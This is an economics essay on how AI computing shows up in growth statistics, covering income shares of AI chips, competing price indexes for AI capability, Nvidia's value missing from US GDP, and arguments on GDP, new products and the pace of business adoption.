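Suppose AI chips earn 1% of national income and the work they do grows 2.5-fold in a year. The logarithmic growth rate is 92%, so the chips add 0.92 percentage points to economic growth. The share stays at 1% only if the price of that work falls about 60%. If the price stayed the same, spending would grow 2.5-fold too.

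Official data give a similar share for computing equipment as a whole. US investment in computers and related equipment has reached about $400 billion a year, or roughly 1.3% of GDP. That figure measures spending on new machines, but the formula uses the yearly income from all installed machines. According to Nordhaus, information-processing equipment made up 3.7% of private fixed assets in 2012. If capital earns a third of national income and this equipment earns the same return as other capital, its share of national income is 1.2%. The true share should be higher, because equipment that loses value quickly has to earn more each year to pay for itself.

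Using either share in the example adds 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points to growth. But both shares include ordinary computers, and Nordhaus's category also includes things like telephone networks and medical scanners. None of these grows 2.5-fold a year.

Korinek and McKelvey come closer to measuring the income of AI chips alone. They start from the electricity that US data centres use, work out how many chips of each type it could run, and value the chips' time at rental prices. They estimate that AI computing in the US was worth $90 billion in 2024, about 0.3% of GDP, and $219 billion in 2025, about 0.7%. The physical amount of computing grew 3.1-fold in 2025, a logarithmic rate of 114%. Multiplying that rate by the average GDP share of 0.5% gives a contribution to growth of about 0.6 percentage points.

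If half of the computing went to research, only about 0.3 of those points came from AI doing work for customers. The research half built models that may raise output later. The formula also assumes that the computing was worth its price. A company that rents chips in the hope of future customers increases the measured share before it has produced anything of value.

AI computing's contribution to economic growth rises quickly if its share of income does. If spending on AI computing kept growing 2.4-fold a year, as it did in 2025, its share of US income would go from 0.7% to 5% in a little over two years. At that share, a 3.1-fold increase in computing would add 5.7 percentage points to growth. Customers in the US alone would have to find uses for AI computing worth about $1.5 trillion a year.

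### Per FLOP or per unit of capability?

National accounts turn spending into a real quantity by dividing it by a price index. If spending on AI doubles and the price halves, the real quantity grows fourfold. Whether this quantity reflects algorithmic progress as well as hardware progress therefore depends on which price is used. A price per FLOP falls only when chips get cheaper, whereas a price per unit of capability also falls when better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

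*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a hard science test for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100. At 13-fold a year, the price of a benchmark score falls by the same factor in 17 months.

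How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the task and on how long models have been able to do it. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It fell 75-fold a year when models first reached a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Some of the early fall may therefore reflect shrinking profit margins rather than technical progress. A reader of their summary raised the opposite problem, that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money.

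*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, based on 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. Individual models' prices fell by only 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7%, from January 2025 to July 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and an index that compares each product only with itself misses the improvement. US statisticians use this kind of index for software in the consumer price index.

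Zhu's preferred index instead estimates, for each month, how price varies with capability across all the models on sale. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89). Half of the total change came in two months of 2025, when new models entered the market, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

The measure of capability is doubtful because developers may have trained their models on some of the benchmark questions. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly fall shrank by 0.40 or 0.51 under two of the three ways of handling measurement error. A price index requires an estimate of how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't give.

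Roodman's index follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's covers all models on offer, including poor bargains. An index for national accounts should reflect what people buy, so the right rate of price change depends on how readily they switch. There is little public data on switching, and posted prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

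Korinek and McKelvey also track the price of the cheapest model at each of several levels of capability. The price per token fell 35-fold a year, but answers became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of AI output fell 16-fold a year.

The table applies each index to the same spending. It assumes the averages above, with spending growing 2.4-fold a year and AI computing's share of income at 0.5%.

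| Price index | What it holds constant | Yearly growth in what a dollar buys | Growth in real quantity | Points added to economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, each model's own price | The AI model | 1.07-fold | 2.6-fold | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI, chip price-performance | Computing speed | 1.49-fold | 3.6-fold | 0.6 |
| Zhu, all models on sale | Capability per token | 1.67-fold | 4.0-fold | 0.7 |
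| Roodman, cheapest model | Benchmark score | 13-fold | 31-fold | 1.7 |
| Korinek and McKelvey, cheapest model | Capability level | 16-fold | 39-fold | 1.8 |

Taken literally, the last two rows are too high, because they apply a price for inference to research computing as well. Korinek and McKelvey use a slower index for research, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate that training efficiency triples each year, and find that the real output of AI as a whole grew about 24-fold in 2025.

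They also calculate an upper bound of 4 percentage points of extra US growth in 2025, if all the improvement passed directly into final products. This is higher than any figure in the table partly because the result depends on the averaging formula when a quantity grows this fast. By their figures, the net output of the AI sector was $102 billion in 2024 and grew more than 27-fold in real terms. That increase equals about 9% of US GDP at 2024 prices but less than 1% at 2025 prices. The official US method averages the two results. At 2023 prices, the AI sector's output in 2025 would be $31 trillion, more than that of the entire US economy.

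Growth accounting can credit better algorithms either to the AI input or to total factor productivity. If economists measure AI input using a price per FLOP, a business that gets more out of the same computing shows higher productivity. If they use a price per unit of capability, the business appears to be using more AI, and its productivity rises less. Both treatments can be right, but a modeller who measures AI input by capability and then adds algorithmic progress as a separate source of growth counts the same gain twice.

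Benchmarks also leave out much of the cost of real work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that businesses pay for failed attempts, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected the cost of a finished task to fall much more slowly than the cost measured on benchmarks. Zhu's data show no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but they can't rule one out because their token counts all come from a single date in 2026.

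### The value missing from US GDP

Building data centres also adds to GDP before anyone uses the AI, but the addition has been small compared with the money spent. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the US imports most of the hardware, and imports don't count as US production.

This explanation is incomplete, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Statisticians calculate GDP as domestic spending plus exports minus imports. Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in the US, pays foreign factories $10,000 to make it and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker then sells it to a US data centre for $50,000. This purchase adds $50,000 to domestic spending, and the import subtracts the same amount. Nvidia's $30,000 margin should count as an export, but customs officials don't record it because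 the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it, so the chip adds nothing to GDP.

Epoch AI checked every export category where the missing value might plausibly appear and did not find it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis explained that neither customs documents nor other sources provide the necessary information. Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made, correctly leaves Nvidia's profit out of its accounts, so the value is also missing from measured world output.

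To estimate the gap, Epoch AI used the operating profit that Nvidia books in the US, which averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025. Adding this profit to GDP raises US growth over the past year by about 0.3 percentage points. If Nvidia's profit kept growing at its recent pace, the understatement would approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028, though few companies sustain such growth for long. Growth is understated only while Nvidia's share of the economy is rising, because a gap that stayed a constant share of GDP would make GDP too low without affecting its growth rate.

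The income side of the national accounts does include Nvidia's profits and wages. Total income should equal GDP, but in early 2026 it was 0.9% lower, partly because people underreport what they earn. An error of 0.3% is therefore within the normal range for national accounts, but it is large enough to affect any test for an acceleration, including Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth.

Goldman Sachs analysts had found a similar discrepancy a year earlier. They estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to US output since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The larger figure equals about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Correcting the accounts would credit the US with more of the value of designing chips, but it would provide little evidence on whether the businesses that use AI have become more productive.

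### Can people get richer while growth slows?

Even perfect statistics could miss a technological explosion. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, starts from the way economists define real growth, as the average growth of all products, weighted by their share of spending:

real growth = sum of (spending share × growth in quantity).

In his main example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows 1% a year. People are better off because they have as much food as before, and music as well. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music. Measured growth is 3% when they spend half their money on each product, and it falls to 1% in the long run. If the quartets then disappeared, people would have only food again, and real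 GDP would be lower than if nobody had ever invented quartets.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose AI-written text starts at 2% of spending and its quantity grows 13-fold a year, while its share of spending halves each year because it is cheap. The text would add about 5 percentage points to growth in the first year, 2.6 in the second and 1.3 in the third. If this went on forever, the total gain in real GDP would be only about 11%, even though the amount of text would grow without limit.

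GDP would still be a good guide to prosperity if everyone wanted the same mix of products regardless of income, but the rich spend a smaller share of their income on food. Trammell accepts that richer countries are better off and that GDP is usually higher in a country's good years. He argues, however, that between possible futures over 20 years or more, the one with faster growth may not be better, because a society that invents many new products can end up with slower measured growth than one that makes more of the old ones.

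His median guess is still that growth will peak at about ten times its current rate. If robots could make everything, including more robots, output could grow enormously fast, and he calls this argument powerful. But he gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or human attention to customers, permanently limits GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. A growth model with only one product can't represent this kind of limit, because that product's share of spending is always 100%.

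### How quickly will businesses use it?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, but they see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones, where AI does worse. A business can't get the full benefit of a better model until it has changed who does what, who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes.

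A November 2026 test of six leading models on Epoch AI's own work fits this view. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on its capabilities index. As long as employees have to check and finish AI's work, their time limits how much of that work a company can use.

The best reply is that AI might not need people as earlier technologies did. Korinek and McKelvey point out that faster computers and the internet raised output by making workers more productive, so the number of workers and the hours in their day limited the gains. An AI system that can do a whole job removes that limit. A new company could then use AI from the start, without reorganising an existing workforce. Trammell adds that once machines do every job better than people, some country will probably allow them to do those jobs, whatever rules other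 countries keep. But he finds it plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could hold growth back considerably for two or three decades.

Sales show that some customers adopt AI very quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports annualised revenue of $65 billion at Anthropic and $40 billion at OpenAI. Together that is still less than 0.1% of world output, but potential supply is far larger than current sales. Chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using frontier models. Running around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Stewart calls it an open question whether there will be demand for so many agents.

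The reply is convincing for jobs that AI can do from start to finish, but there are still few of those, and Kapoor and his colleagues' view fits the present evidence better. Their view could quickly become less relevant if AI learned to do open-ended work reliably. Until then, slow adoption can make the same total gain add much less to growth each year. If AI eventually raised output by 50%, the gain would add about 1.6% a year when spread evenly over 25 years, compared with 8.4% a year over five.
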